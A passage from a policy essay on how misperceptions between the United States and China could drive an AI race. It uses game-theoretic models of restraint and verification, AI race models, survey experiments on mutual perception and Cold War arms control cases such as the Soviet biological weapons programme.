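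According to notes at adambrown.info, Jervis argued in a 1988 chapter that war is most likely when a state overestimates others' hostility but underestimates their capabilities. A government that made both mistakes about a rival's AI would think that it had to race and that it would win easily.

Spirals can also start without any misperception. Van Evera, in *Three Types of Spirals*, describes one type in which a state takes measures for its own security knowing that they also threaten others. Better information would not stop this spiral, because the state already understands the threat it poses. He also complains that Jervis never spelled out the elements of a spiral, which he says held back research. In real conflicts, the causes are hard to tell apart. Levy (1983), in *Misperception and the Causes of War*, pays particular attention to how to identify a misperception and how to judge whether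 it contributed to a war.

### When restraint pays

Game theory can show how wrong a belief has to be before it changes what a government should do. In an assurance game, each side prefers mutual restraint but will restrain itself only if it expects the other to do so. Suppose that two countries each decide whether to hold back their most dangerous AI development or to race, and that one of them values the outcomes like this:

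| | Rival restrains itself | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **It restrains itself** | 4 | 0 |
| **It races** | 3 | 2 |

Each side does better if both hold back than if it races alone, because even the winner might lose control of the AI it builds. It does worst if it holds back while its rival races ahead.

Let p be the chance that the rival restrains itself. Restraint is worth 4p on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Restraint is worth at least as much as racing only if 4p is at least 2 + p, so p must be at least 2/3.

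Suppose p is really 0.75. Restraint is then worth 3 and racing 2.75, so the country should hold back. But if its leaders misread p as 0.5, they will think restraint is worth 2 and racing 2.5, so they will race and end the cooperation that both countries wanted.

Misplaced trust can also do harm. If p is really 0.4, restraint is worth 1.6 and racing 2.4, so a government that trusts its rival by mistake loses 0.8 on average, compared with only 0.25 for misplaced distrust at p = 0.75. With these numbers, Jervis's warning is sound, and an unsure government may be right to lean towards suspicion.

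These losses depend on the payoffs and on how far the true p is from the threshold. If mutual restraint were worth 10 instead of 4, the loss from misplaced distrust at p = 0.75 would rise from 0.25 to 4.75, and trusting a rival at p = 0.4 would no longer be a mistake. The figure of 0.25 also applies only if the rival's behaviour stays the same. If the rival responds by racing too, each country gets 2 instead of the 4 it could have had.

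The nuclear non-proliferation regime works somewhat like an assurance game. Kaplow argues in a 2022 article that each member is willing to comply only if others do, and is often unsure whether they are complying. The regime's track record helps reduce this uncertainty. A new AI agreement would have no track record, so first impressions of the rival would matter more.

### What verification changes

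Suppose the country has inspectors who detect a rival's racing in time with probability 0.8. If they do, the country can join the race and get 2 instead of 0. Restraint against a racing rival is then worth 0.8 × 2, or 1.6, on average. Restraint is at least as good as racing if 4p + 1.6(1 − p) ≥ 2 + p, so the threshold for p falls from 2/3 to about 0.29.

With inspections, a government restrains itself even if it trusts its rival at 0.5 when the correct figure is 0.75. This is the arithmetic behind the view that verification can substitute for trust. But the government has to believe that the inspections work. If it thought inspectors would catch racing only half the time, its threshold for restraint would be 0.5, and it would race against a rival it trusted at 0.4 even though restraint was the better choice.

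If the inspectors are removed and the payoff for racing alone rises from 3 to 5, restraint is still worth 4p, but racing is worth 5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 3p. Restraint would be as good as racing only if p were at least 2, which is impossible for a probability, so even a government certain of its rival's restraint would do better by racing. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Correcting misperceptions of the rival's behaviour cannot help here, because no belief about that behaviour makes restraint worthwhile.

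Verification can still help, but only if it works in both directions. With a payoff of 5 for racing alone, a country's inspectors protect it from its rival but don't reduce its own temptation to cheat. If the rival also has inspectors, and joins the race when they detect cheating, the expected payoff from cheating falls to 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 5, or 2.6, and the threshold is about 0.22. A government that wants an agreement therefore has a reason to let foreign inspectors in, since their presence makes its promise believable.

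Whether the contest over AI is an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma depends on how much a lead would be worth and how dangerous it would be to pursue one. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models a possible moratorium on superintelligence, represents the value of a lead as a "Winner's Advantage" that ranges from 0, where coming first brings nothing extra, to 1, where the winner takes all. It sets the risk of catastrophe from racing at 15 percent. Nobody knows the true value of either. Two governments could understand each other's plans perfectly and still race because both had overestimated the benefits of winning.

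### Kydd's costly signals

In the assurance game, a country that wants mutual restraint has to convince its rival that it does. Announcements are weak evidence, because a country that planned to cheat would make them too. The political scientist Andrew Kydd studied what a state could do instead. His book *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005) addresses the idea that cooperation is difficult at best in a world with no authority above states, an idea its reviewer Slantchev calls established.

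Kydd distinguishes trustworthy states, which prefer mutual cooperation, from untrustworthy ones, which would rather exploit a cooperative rival. A trustworthy state can prove that it is trustworthy with a costly signal, a cooperative step that an untrustworthy state would not take. Yoder and Haynes (2020), who tested the model in laboratory experiments, explain that the signal must be costly enough to be credible but not so costly that a trustworthy state would not risk it. Kydd's central result is that reassurance is possible if trustworthy states will take greater risks for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy states will.

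The payoffs above can illustrate this, though the numbers are not Kydd's. Suppose a trustworthy state gets 3 for racing alone, an untrustworthy one gets 5, and each side thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the other is trustworthy. In a single decision, 50 percent would be too low for restraint, since the threshold is 2/3.

But suppose the countries split the decision into two steps, with part of the stakes in each. In the first step, trustworthy states hold back and untrustworthy ones race. Trustworthy states hold back again in the second step only if both sides did so in the first. The table gives the average payoff from each choice in the first step.

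| Share of the stakes in the first step | Trustworthy state: restrain / race | Untrustworthy state: pretend / race |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.8 / 2.1 | 3.2 / 2.3 |
| 60% | 2.4 / 2.3 | 2.6 / 2.9 |
| 90% | 2.1 / 2.45 | 2.15 / 3.35 |

In the 60 percent row, a trustworthy state that restrains itself gets the full 4 if its rival is trustworthy. If its rival is untrustworthy, the state gets nothing from the first step and 0.8 (2 × 0.4) from the second. The average is 2.4, slightly better than racing. An untrustworthy state does better by racing at once than by feigning restraint, so restraint in the first step proves that a state is trustworthy.

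If only 20 percent were at stake in the first step, an untrustworthy state would show restraint then and cheat in the second, so restraint would not show that a state could be trusted. Even a trustworthy state would find restraint too risky if 90 percent were at stake.

If each side thought there was only a 20 percent chance that the other was trustworthy, no first step of any size would work in this example. But Yoder and Haynes note that some scholars think well-meaning states should always be able to find a suitable signal, even when distrust is high.

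China's support for UNESCO's voluntary recommendation on AI ethics was a signal that required little sacrifice, like the 20 percent step. Letting independent monitors into AI companies would be a signal that required much more, because it would mean giving up some secrecy and would make cheating harder.

The rival also has to understand the signal. Jervis suggests that people who have spent a long time on a plan tend to think its message will be obvious to everyone. In the first eighteen months of the Second World War, Germany and, to a lesser extent, Britain wanted to keep limits on what they bombed. Each knew its own limits and its reasons for apparent exceptions, such as the German attack on Rotterdam, and wrongly assumed the other side understood them. A government that slowed its AI development as a signal could likewise assume its rival understood, when the rival actually thought a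 technical problem had caused the slowdown.

### When more information makes an AI race riskier

Some formal models of AI races show that knowing more about each other can make rivals less safe.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly assigned capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, for example, its AI works with probability 0.7 and causes a disaster with probability 0.3.

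A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a working AI and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 minus its "enmity" towards that rival. At an enmity of 1, losing is as bad as a disaster, so a team has a strong incentive to skimp on safety.

Armstrong and colleagues compare three situations, in which teams know nobody's capability (not even their own), only their own, or everyone's. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster for two teams. The capability range is the gap between the lowest and highest possible capability. When this range is large, skill matters more than cutting corners.

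| | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, capability range 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Enmity 0.5, capability range 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest in both rows because a team that doesn't know where it stands can't tell whether cutting corners will help. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the risks, and a weak team wins only if its rivals are weak too. When everyone's capability is public, the leader cuts corners whenever a rival is close behind. In the first row, close races are more common than races between two weak teams, so public information is the most dangerous. In the second row, where there is less enmity and less depends on skill, public information is safer than private information.

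Luck plays no part in this model, since the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a similar race between two states. It calls a race "decisive" if a small lead in performance greatly increases the chance of winning. In a race that isn't decisive, a state gains little by cutting corners, because luck may determine the result anyway.

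Emery-Xu and colleagues find that when capabilities are public, states that learn they are far apart in capability compete less, while states that learn they are close reduce safety sharply. The second effect outweighs the first only in very decisive races. In less decisive races, public information is safer than private information. Knowing nothing is still at least as safe as knowing only one's own capability.

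The effect of the gap's size varies between models. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) study when states deploy a technology before they have learned how to make it safe. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, Stafford and colleagues found that a larger gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high, presumably because a state that dreads losing will take risks to catch up.

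These results complicate the case for measuring how far Chinese models are behind American ones. If governments believed that a small lead would decide the race, publishing a new test result that showed a smaller gap than people had thought could lead both sides to take more risks.

But the models do not show that misperceptions are harmless or useful, because their players know the true odds even though they lack information. A state with a misperception has the odds wrong. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that a state may invest too much in speed if it overestimates its rival, and give the American missile programme as an example. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By the time American officials learned of their mistake in 1961, the United States had 40 of these missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

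### Transparency about who is slowing down

In Armstrong's model, teams choose their safety level once and cannot respond to each other. In two newer models, the players can observe and react to each other. These players are companies, but the economists who built the models think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study two firms whose research raises the risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. Each firm can stop permanently, and the other learns of this only after a delay. Each also fears that its rival may be a "crazy type" that never stops. The results depend on how likely each firm thinks it is that the other is rational:

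- With low trust, neither firm ever stops, and disaster is certain.
- With medium trust, rational firms may both stop at once, or both may race forever.
- With high trust, stopping first becomes worthwhile, and endless racing between rational firms becomes less likely as trust grows.

This model gives the clearest formal reason to worry about misperceptions. An official who wrongly thought a rival's leaders would never stop, whatever the danger, would be treating a rational player as a crazy one. If both sides made this mistake, they could race to disaster even though each would have stopped for the other. The model does not include such mistakes directly, because both firms start with the correct odds.

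In *Racing to Ruin*, faster news about a rival can undermine cooperation. In one example, each firm thinks there is about an 8 percent chance that its rival is rational, which can be enough for both to stop at once because the danger is so great. But if the average delay in news falls below about 2.3 units of time, each firm prefers to keep going until it has confirmed that the other has stopped, and cooperation collapses. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when the delay falls below about 0.56. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore be worse than no improvement.

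In a second model, from Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), firms can slow down and speed up again. They assume that safety research advances at a steady rate and that disaster becomes possible only when the leading firm gets ahead of that research. Fudenberg and Koh compare racing with pacing, which means advancing no faster than safety research.

The outcome depends on how dangerous racing is, which Fudenberg and Koh measure as a rate of disaster. In one example, pacing cannot last if the rate is below 0.5, because the danger is too small to outweigh the profits. Above 1, racing at full speed no longer makes sense, even against a rival that always races. Between 0.5 and 1, both racing and pacing can last, and each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do, so misperceptions of the rival matter most in this range. Below 0.5, cooperation would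 fail even if the firms had accurate beliefs about each other.

Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain in the middle range. If a firm's progress becomes visible only when it releases a model, the firm can race in secret and build a lead before its rival notices. The threat of a renewed race deters this only up to a certain delay, beyond which the firm gains by cheating. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that placing outside evaluators within the companies could shorten the delay.

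This is consistent with Armstrong and colleagues, because the two papers concern different kinds of information. In *Racing to the Precipice*, teams with no agreement learn who is ahead, which can tempt them to cut corners on safety. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms learn whether a rival is still holding back, which lets them respond if it cheats. A government might therefore want to know whether its rival is keeping an agreement without either side publishing exactly how capable its models are. But these two kinds of information are hard to separate in practice, and Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can interfere with building trust.

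When analysts apply these models to the United States and China, they usually treat each country as a single player, which is the mistake Jervis warned about. Suppose Beijing sincerely wants restraint and five Chinese companies can build dangerous AI models. If each company independently complies with probability 0.9, the chance that all five comply is only about 0.59. In the assurance game without inspectors, an American government that thought of China as one player would put p at 0.9 and hold back. The true p would be below the 2/3 needed to justify holding back, so the American government's trust would be misplaced even though it was right about what Beijing wanted.

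## Surveys and experiments on how rivals judge each other

Jervis argued mainly from history, and the game theorists used mathematics. Survey experiments test some of the same ideas on ordinary people by giving randomly chosen groups different information or instructions and comparing their answers.

The political scientists Joshua Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek ran the closest test of the security dilemma between the United States and China, using parallel experiments conducted in the two countries in 2016 and published in 2024. *Perceiving a Competitor*, a US Army War College monograph (Abbe, 2026), describes the results. When respondents considered conflicts set in the South China Sea and Hawaii, people in each country thought their own side was acting defensively and the other side offensively. Chinese respondents judged American intentions far more harshly than Americans judged Chinese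 ones.

Kertzer and his colleagues asked some respondents to consider, before answering, how the conflict looked from the other side. Many scholars had hoped that this exercise, known as perspective-taking, would make people less hostile. It made Americans more willing to step back in response to a Chinese step back. Chinese respondents, however, saw an American step back as weakness, and perspective-taking made them more inclined to escalate.

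*Patriotism or Pressure* (2025), which appears to reanalyse the same data, reports instead that perspective-taking reduces support for escalation. The Chinese result may therefore depend on how researchers analyse the answers, and someone should repeat the experiment before governments rely on it. Single studies in this field often fail to replicate. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) describes attempts to replicate 274 published claims, of which 151, or 55 percent, held up.

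The American result may also be out of date. Abbe suspects that Americans might now react more as Chinese respondents did in 2016, because the share of Americans who call China an enemy rose to a peak of 42 percent in 2024. But American opinion has since softened, with 27 percent viewing China favourably in 2026, up from 14 percent in 2023.

Mark Bell and Quek tried four other ways to make Americans and Chinese feel less threatened, in early 2020 and again in mid-2023. They prompted respondents to think about trade ties, nuclear weapons, the difference between offensive and defensive weapons, or the security dilemma, in which each side's precautions can frighten the other. None of these prompts easily reduced the sense of threat, according to the summary on the University of Hong Kong's *Faculty members* page.

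People also act on their distrust when money is at stake. In *How Defensive Aggression Contributes to Great Power Conflict*, Gries had 115 students from the United States, 106 from China and 99 from Japan play a game in which either player could strike first. Chinese and Japanese students attacked each other and Americans more often than they attacked their compatriots. When Yoder and Haynes tested Kydd's model in the laboratory, participants cooperated less than the model predicts, and reassurance depended heavily on their initial trust in each other.

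### Why considering a rival's view can backfire

Perspective-taking seems to strengthen whatever relationship already exists. Abbe describes an experiment in which students in China's Zhejiang province decided how much money to send to a partner. Those who considered the partner's perspective sent more when the game was cooperative and less when it was competitive. In another study, people who took a competitor's perspective became more willing to lie, apparently because they expected the competitor to be selfish and wanted to protect themselves.

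Taking a rival's perspective can still help when both sides do it. In a simulated arms race between pairs of Canadians, pairs who were better at understanding each other's thinking made larger joint gains and reached peaceful outcomes more often, while pairs who felt more sympathy for each other reached them less often. An official may therefore gain more from working out what a rival wants than from sympathizing with it.

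People also often get the other side's perspective wrong. In *Effort versus accuracy*, Landau-Wells (2024) asked half of 839 Americans why they found climate change or illegal immigration dangerous. The other half guessed what people worried about the issue would say. Guessers who also considered it dangerous did better than chance, but those who didn't were right less often than chance, although their wrong guesses came closer to the truth than random ones. Asking people to think first about the worried person's emotions made no difference.

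Nobody was trying to deceive anyone in that experiment, and all the participants lived in the same country. Understanding a foreign rival's fears is probably harder. An American official who thinks loss of control over AI is science fiction might sincerely try to understand why a Chinese official worries about it and still conclude that the worry is a negotiating tactic.

In *Perspective Taking Through Partisan Eyes*, Casler and Groves asked some Americans to take the perspective of the leader of China or India, and then asked whether the United States should accept treaty requirements to cut carbon emissions or to stop developing tactical nuclear weapons. The exercise increased support for the treaty requirements mainly among people with weak party loyalties. It worked by making them feel warmer towards the other country, and did not seem to improve their strategic reasoning. That warmth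 could fade at the next crisis, and it could also lead people to support a bad treaty.

### Proposals that come from a rival

People tend to value a proposal less when a rival makes it, a tendency psychologists call reactive devaluation. In the 1980s Constance Stillinger, Lee Ross and colleagues asked American pedestrians about a plan for deep cuts in both superpowers' nuclear weapons. When the researchers said the plan came from President Reagan, 90 percent thought it favoured the United States or treated both sides equally. The figure was 80 percent when they attributed it to unnamed analysts and 44 percent when they attributed it to the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. Ross and others later found a similar effect in Israel, where Jewish respondents liked an Israeli peace proposal less if they thought Palestinians had written it.

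This reaction is sometimes reasonable. A government knows better than its rival how a proposal would affect its own forces, so the offer itself gives the rival reason to look for a catch. The reaction becomes a bias when people still rate the proposal lower after checking its terms, or when they reject something they would have proposed themselves. Kertzer gives the second case as his example in the Harvard Gazette's *Would Russia have invaded if only Putin made the call* (2022).

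Governments usually decide in groups, so Kertzer and three co-authors tested whether groups are less prone to such errors than individuals. *Hawkish biases and group decision making* reports three large online experiments on reactive devaluation and two other biases that make people more hawkish. Groups were just as biased as individuals, and it made little difference whether a group had a leader or whether its members had similar backgrounds.

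The difference between 80 and 44 percent in the American study suggests that an AI safety proposal might do better coming from neutral experts than from Washington or Beijing. But negotiators would have a chance to study the details, unlike the pedestrians who answered one question.

### What each public thinks the other wants

According to the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Americans Say US Tariffs on China Have Been Bad for Both Nations*, 78 percent of Americans say China wants to play a dominant role in the world. In a 2025 poll by the Council and the Carter Center, only 41 percent of Chinese people agreed.

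This 37-point gap suggests that Americans who assume ordinary Chinese people share an ambition to dominate are often mistaken. It does not show that Americans are wrong about the aims of China's leaders, which the Chinese public may not know or may not want to tell a pollster. A decade earlier, Carnegie Endowment (2015) reported that a considerable part of the Chinese public thought China should not lead the world, or should do so only jointly with the United States.

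Researchers can measure errors about values more directly by comparing guesses with what people say about themselves. Abbe describes a study in which Shira Mor and colleagues asked American and British students to estimate the values of Chinese students. The American and British students overestimated how much the Chinese students put the group before the individual, although the two sides' values were quite similar. In a related test, American adults guessed more accurately after thinking about what they had in common with a Chinese student.

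In another study that Abbe cites, Americans said they would prefer to reduce military activity in the South China Sea but generally expected Chinese citizens to prefer escalation. Those who felt similar to Chinese people were more likely to expect them to share their own preference. Assuming similarity could make predictions more or less accurate, depending on whether the similarity is real. One such error is to assume that Chinese officials mean the same thing by "safety" as American researchers do.

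These studies made people's guesses more accurate, but did not establish how long the improvement lasts or whether it changes which policies people support.

Many Americans also seem to be wrong about who leads in AI. In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) asked US adults which country was more advanced in developing it:

| | United States | Both equally | China | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
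| All adults | 12% | 18% | 36% | 33% |
| Republicans and leaners | 17% | 20% | 30% | 33% |
| Democrats and leaners | 9% | 16% | 43% | 32% |
| Use AI chatbots | 16% | 20% | 36% | 28% |
| Do not use them | 9% | 16% | 36% | 38% |

Three times as many people said China leads in AI as said the United States does, although US government tests that spring had found a leading Chinese model to be about eight months behind the best American ones. Some respondents may have been thinking of robots or factories, where the comparison could be different. People who use chatbots were as likely as everyone else to say that China leads. It is unclear how this belief affects their views on policy, since someone who thinks China is ahead might want to race harder or might be more supportive of an agreement that slows both countries.

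### Polls on AI safety and cooperation with China

Americans say they want more cooperation with China when the question is general. The Star's *US-China cooperation backed by most Americans, new national survey reveals* (2026) reports that a June 2025 poll by the Committee of 100, a civic group, found broad support for working together on "diplomatic issues and policies that affect both countries". Respondents could have been thinking of tariffs or student visas rather than AI.

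Support may be weaker for the kinds of cooperation that an AI agreement could require. American Compass, a conservative think tank, found most Americans sceptical of sharing technology with China. YouGov's *U.S.-China Relations* (2026) surveyed 1,068 adult citizens in May and found that 16 percent had a favourable opinion of Xi Jinping and 44 percent an unfavourable one.

Other polls ask whether Americans would give up some of their country's AI lead for safety. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* found that most voters who had to choose in April 2026 preferred stricter AI rules even if the United States might lose its lead. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports a similar result from a poll for the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organisations that wants AI companies to respect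 copyright.

Forced choices like these can exaggerate support if the question makes one side sound better. To try to avoid this, the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) paired most options with the strongest objection to them and asked some questions in several ways. Voters still preferred required safeguards to both no regulation and a ban. The margin of error was 4.2 percentage points.

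These answers undermine the claim that American voters will reject any safety rule that might help China catch up. But they concern rules that the United States would impose on its own companies. A voter could support those rules and still reject a treaty with China, because a treaty depends on whether China complies. A better question would describe a particular measure, such as a duty to report serious AI incidents to the other government, and what each country would have to reveal.

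### Whether officials think like the public

These results matter for an AI agreement only if officials react in similar ways or care what voters think.

Officials seem to react much as ordinary people do. In 2022 Kertzer combined 162 pairs of results from experiments that gave the same treatment to political elites and to ordinary people. He concluded that political scientists exaggerate how differently the two groups make decisions. Many of the differences in their attitudes came from the elites' basic demographics rather than their expertise. A result from the public is therefore a reasonable first guess about officials, though it leaves out the intelligence reports, career incentives and long meetings that also affect their decisions.

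Meetings can make first impressions harder to change. In another of Kertzer's studies, published in 2025, groups started with a higher estimate of an adversary's resolve than individuals did and revised it less when new information arrived. Kertzer and three colleagues also studied 2,685 discussions between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988, and found that presidents were more likely to choose conflict as hawks came to dominate the debate, whatever the president's own leanings.

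The same signal can also convince one official and not another. In an experiment with members of Israel's parliament, general outlook on foreign policy affected how credible they found a costly signal, but military or political experience did not. If this applies to reassurance as well as threats, a Chinese concession on AI could persuade Americans who already favour talks but not others.

Some evidence about officials is more encouraging. Baker (2019) interviewed former US officials for *The Empathic Foundations of Security Dilemma De-escalation* and argues that empathy helped Washington reduce tensions with Iran. Unlike survey respondents, diplomats who meet their counterparts for months can test their guesses about them. However, people who took part in a successful negotiation may overestimate how much their own insight contributed.

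Officials who hold accurate views may also keep them quiet. Cerny and Truex (2024) interviewed more than 50 people in Washington's foreign policy community and surveyed nearly 500. They found a wide range of opinion on China, but about a quarter of those surveyed reported professional pressure to sound more hawkish. Many feared that others would think them naive or compromised because of their ties to China. The Wire China notes that when moderates stay silent, others may mistake the hawkish view for a consensus. Correcting someone's misperception in private would do little good if they still repeat it in public. Comparable evidence on AI experts or officials who handle AI is hard to find.

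Politicians can also be wrong about their own voters. Kertzer and colleagues (2026) compared surveys of 4,852 American foreign policy elites and 13,687 members of the public between 2004 and 2024, and found that elites consistently thought the public was more isolationist than it was. The questions covered foreign policy in general, but a similar error about AI could lead officials to reject an agreement that voters would accept.

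Chinese leaders have to consider public opinion as well, although they can do more to shape it. Quek and Alastair Iain Johnston tested in a 2015 experiment in China how a leader could make concessions in a territorial crisis. Approval rose when the leader justified the concessions by citing China's peaceful identity or the cost of conflict to its development, or accepted United Nations mediation. It fell when the leader backed down in response to American military threats. In later national experiments, Quek and Samuel Chan found that the government's own persuasion methods made citizens more willing to cooperate with a foreign rival, even when their feelings about the rival did not change. The methods worked less well on highly patriotic people.

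How the other side describes a deal matters too. Quek and John Koo found during the US-China trade war that Beijing could reduce public anger about backing down by presenting it as a win. Washington could spoil this effect by calling the outcome a win in the same terms, even when the United States had backed down. An American president who boasted about an AI agreement could make it harder for China to accept.

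### How to test whether a correction matters

No experiment seems to have corrected people's beliefs about social credit or Chinese AI rules and then measured their support for a safety agreement. The nearest studies did only part of this. The Chinese students who learned about the repressive uses of social credit were asked only about social credit itself. Schweinberger surveyed 4,181 people in the United States and China and found that rhetoric accusing China of breaking its promises affects attitudes to cooperation, but the study was about trade.

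An American version of the missing experiment could assign people at random to read one of four short texts:

| Group | Text |
|---|---|
| Baseline | an article that has nothing to do with China |
| Goodwill | a pleasant, true story about China that does not mention its government |
| Social credit | China has no single citizen score, but courts and agencies keep blacklists, and travel bans are real |
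| AI rules | Chinese companies need official clearance to release a chatbot, but the rules focus on political content and do little about models used only inside a laboratory |

The experiment includes the goodwill text because of what Casler and Groves found. If that text raised support for an agreement as much as the corrections did, the corrections would probably be working through warmer feelings rather than better information. Both corrections include unflattering facts so that the experiment does not replace one misperception with another.

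Participants would then say what they believe about China and whether they support two specific agreements, one to report serious AI incidents and one to limit the most dangerous development under inspection. *Foreign influencer operations* (2026), a study of TikTok's effect on American views of China, uses the broader question of whether the United States "should cooperate closely with China on security issues", which can't separate support for each agreement. Researchers could also randomly vary whether the proposal comes from Washington, Beijing or neutral experts, to test for reactive devaluation. They should ask the same people again a month later to see whether any effect lasts.

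The experiment would need more than 6,200 people, in four groups of about 1,560, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise of five percentage points in support for an agreement, assuming half of the baseline group supports it. An experiment with about 500 foreign policy professionals, as in Cerny and Truex's survey, could reliably detect only a difference of about 12 points or more, even with just two groups.

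Suppose the text on AI rules raises support for an agreement by 3 points, and raises the share of people who know that China restricts chatbots by 30 points, from 30 to 60 percent. If the text affects support only through that belief, its effect on the 30 percent of people who changed their belief would be about 3 ÷ 0.3, or 10 points.

A parallel experiment in China could correct respondents' mistaken beliefs about the United States, such as the idea that American proposals to slow AI would bind only Chinese companies. As with the surveys on social credit, respondents might be guarded about politics.

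If people in either country learned the facts but supported an agreement no more than before, correcting the public's misperceptions would be a poor way to win support for AI safety cooperation. If support rose for incident reports but not for inspections, the remaining obstacle would more likely be doubt that the other side would comply.

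## Arms control cases in which one side misread the other

Some Cold War cases come closer than survey experiments to showing whether a government's mistake about a rival ever damaged a treaty, because defectors, measurements or satellite photographs later revealed what was true. Survey experiments can show only how people react to a rival. In one case, Soviet officials reportedly thought that the United States was secretly keeping biological weapons it had given up, while Western governments missed an enormous Soviet programme. In another, American officials overestimated the size of Soviet nuclear tests. In a third, they expected hundreds of Soviet missiles that did not exist.

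### Biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon ended the American programme to develop biological weapons. Over the next three years the United States destroyed its stocks in front of American and foreign journalists. In April 1972 both superpowers signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons.

By then Soviet leaders had decided to do the opposite. According to Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, they chose sometime between 1969 and 1971 to build a much larger programme that would use genetic engineering to make germs deadlier or drug-resistant. Most of the expansion came after they signed the convention.

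Zilinskas and Milton Leitenberg, who wrote a history of the Soviet biological weapons programme, interviewed scientists who had worked in its laboratories. All the scientists remembered briefings at which the KGB told them that the Americans were still developing biological weapons and that the Soviet Union had to do the same. The KGB usually said that Washington had closed its military laboratories and moved the work to universities and companies.

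American openness did little to dispel this belief. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, led a visit to a former weapons site that was becoming a cancer research centre, and complained that the visit was superficial. His complaint was reasonable, because a tour of one site could not rule out that the work had moved to another.

Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reports Leitenberg and Zilinskas's finding that American intelligence operatives also encouraged the belief by spreading false stories about a secret programme. One channel was reportedly Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence general working for the Americans. The two historians conclude that, at the least, Soviet officials seem to have increased production of an anthrax weapon because they wrongly thought the United States was doing so.

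Soviet officers probably also read too much into American publications. In 1970 a US Army college journal printed an article on weapons that would harm only certain ethnic groups. In the Soviet Union such an article would almost always have meant that the government approved the idea, and Zilinskas thinks Soviet officers assumed the US government had approved it too. This fits Jervis's hypothesis that governments see their rivals as more centralised than those rivals are.

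But Soviet leaders had many other reasons to expand the programme. It dated from 1928, so they already had institutes and staff. The General Staff worried about nuclear war with the United States and about China's much larger population. Soviet biology had also fallen far behind, partly because Stalin and Khrushchev had backed Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, wanted money to catch up. He supposedly said that nobody would pay for ten new drugs, but one weapon would get full support.

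General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the weapons programme, had to defend it against officers who thought nuclear weapons had made it pointless. The idea of a secret American programme was a convenient argument for both men. Zilinskas calls distrust of Nixon's decision an important influence, but the paper's final list of six factors includes it only as part of the case that scientists made to the Politburo.

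Some of the people who spread the story probably knew it was false. Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence must have seen reports that the American programme had ended. If so, they did not misread the Americans themselves, though they may have misled the officials they briefed.

Soviet leaders also wanted a weapon that their enemies did not know about and could not defend against. Believing Nixon would have strengthened this motive, because such a weapon is more useful if the other side has none. Convincing them that the United States had stopped might have reduced anthrax production, but probably would not have ended the programme. Nobody can be sure, because Russia still keeps the documents secret and the scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed were not cleared to know how their leaders decided.

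The West trusted the Soviet Union too much, or at least knew too little. The convention has no system of inspections because American and Soviet negotiators dropped the on-site checks in an earlier British draft. Biopreparat, the organisation that ran much of the Soviet programme, posed as a civilian body. Secrecy was tight even within the Soviet government. In the early 1990s, American researchers interviewed former Soviet planners and analysts about military strategy, and the word "biological" never appears in the two volumes that resulted.

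In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk and drifted over part of the city. The accident gave Western governments reason to suspect a biological weapons programme, but they learned its scale only after Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its scientists, defected in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the Soviet Union had broken the Biological Weapons Convention. By then the West had relied on the treaty for two decades, and NATO countries were poorly prepared for a biological attack.

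Western governments overestimated the Soviet Union's secret chemical arsenal while underestimating another of its secret arsenals. Soviet deception led Western officials to think that Moscow was well ahead in chemical weapons and likely to use them in a war, but Soviet planners gave these weapons a minor role.

After the discovery, it was still unclear what Russia was doing. In September 1992 Russia promised to let American and British visitors into its biological facilities, but it never opened the military institutes. Since Vladimir Putin came to power, Russian officials have again denied that an offensive programme existed.

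### The 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests

In July 1974 Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits underground nuclear tests larger than 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Both governments said they were observing it from 1976, although the US Senate did not approve it until 1990.

The United States estimated the size, or yield, of Soviet tests from seismic stations outside the country. These recorded P waves, the first waves to arrive from an explosion. Van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, give the general formula:

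magnitude = A + B × log₁₀(yield in kilotons) + correction

Seismologists work out A and B from explosions of known size, and the correction allows for differences in rock between test sites. The American government kept its own values secret, but Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998), in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, give published formulas for both countries' main sites:

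- Nevada: magnitude = 3.92 + 0.81 × log₁₀(yield)
- Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan: magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield)

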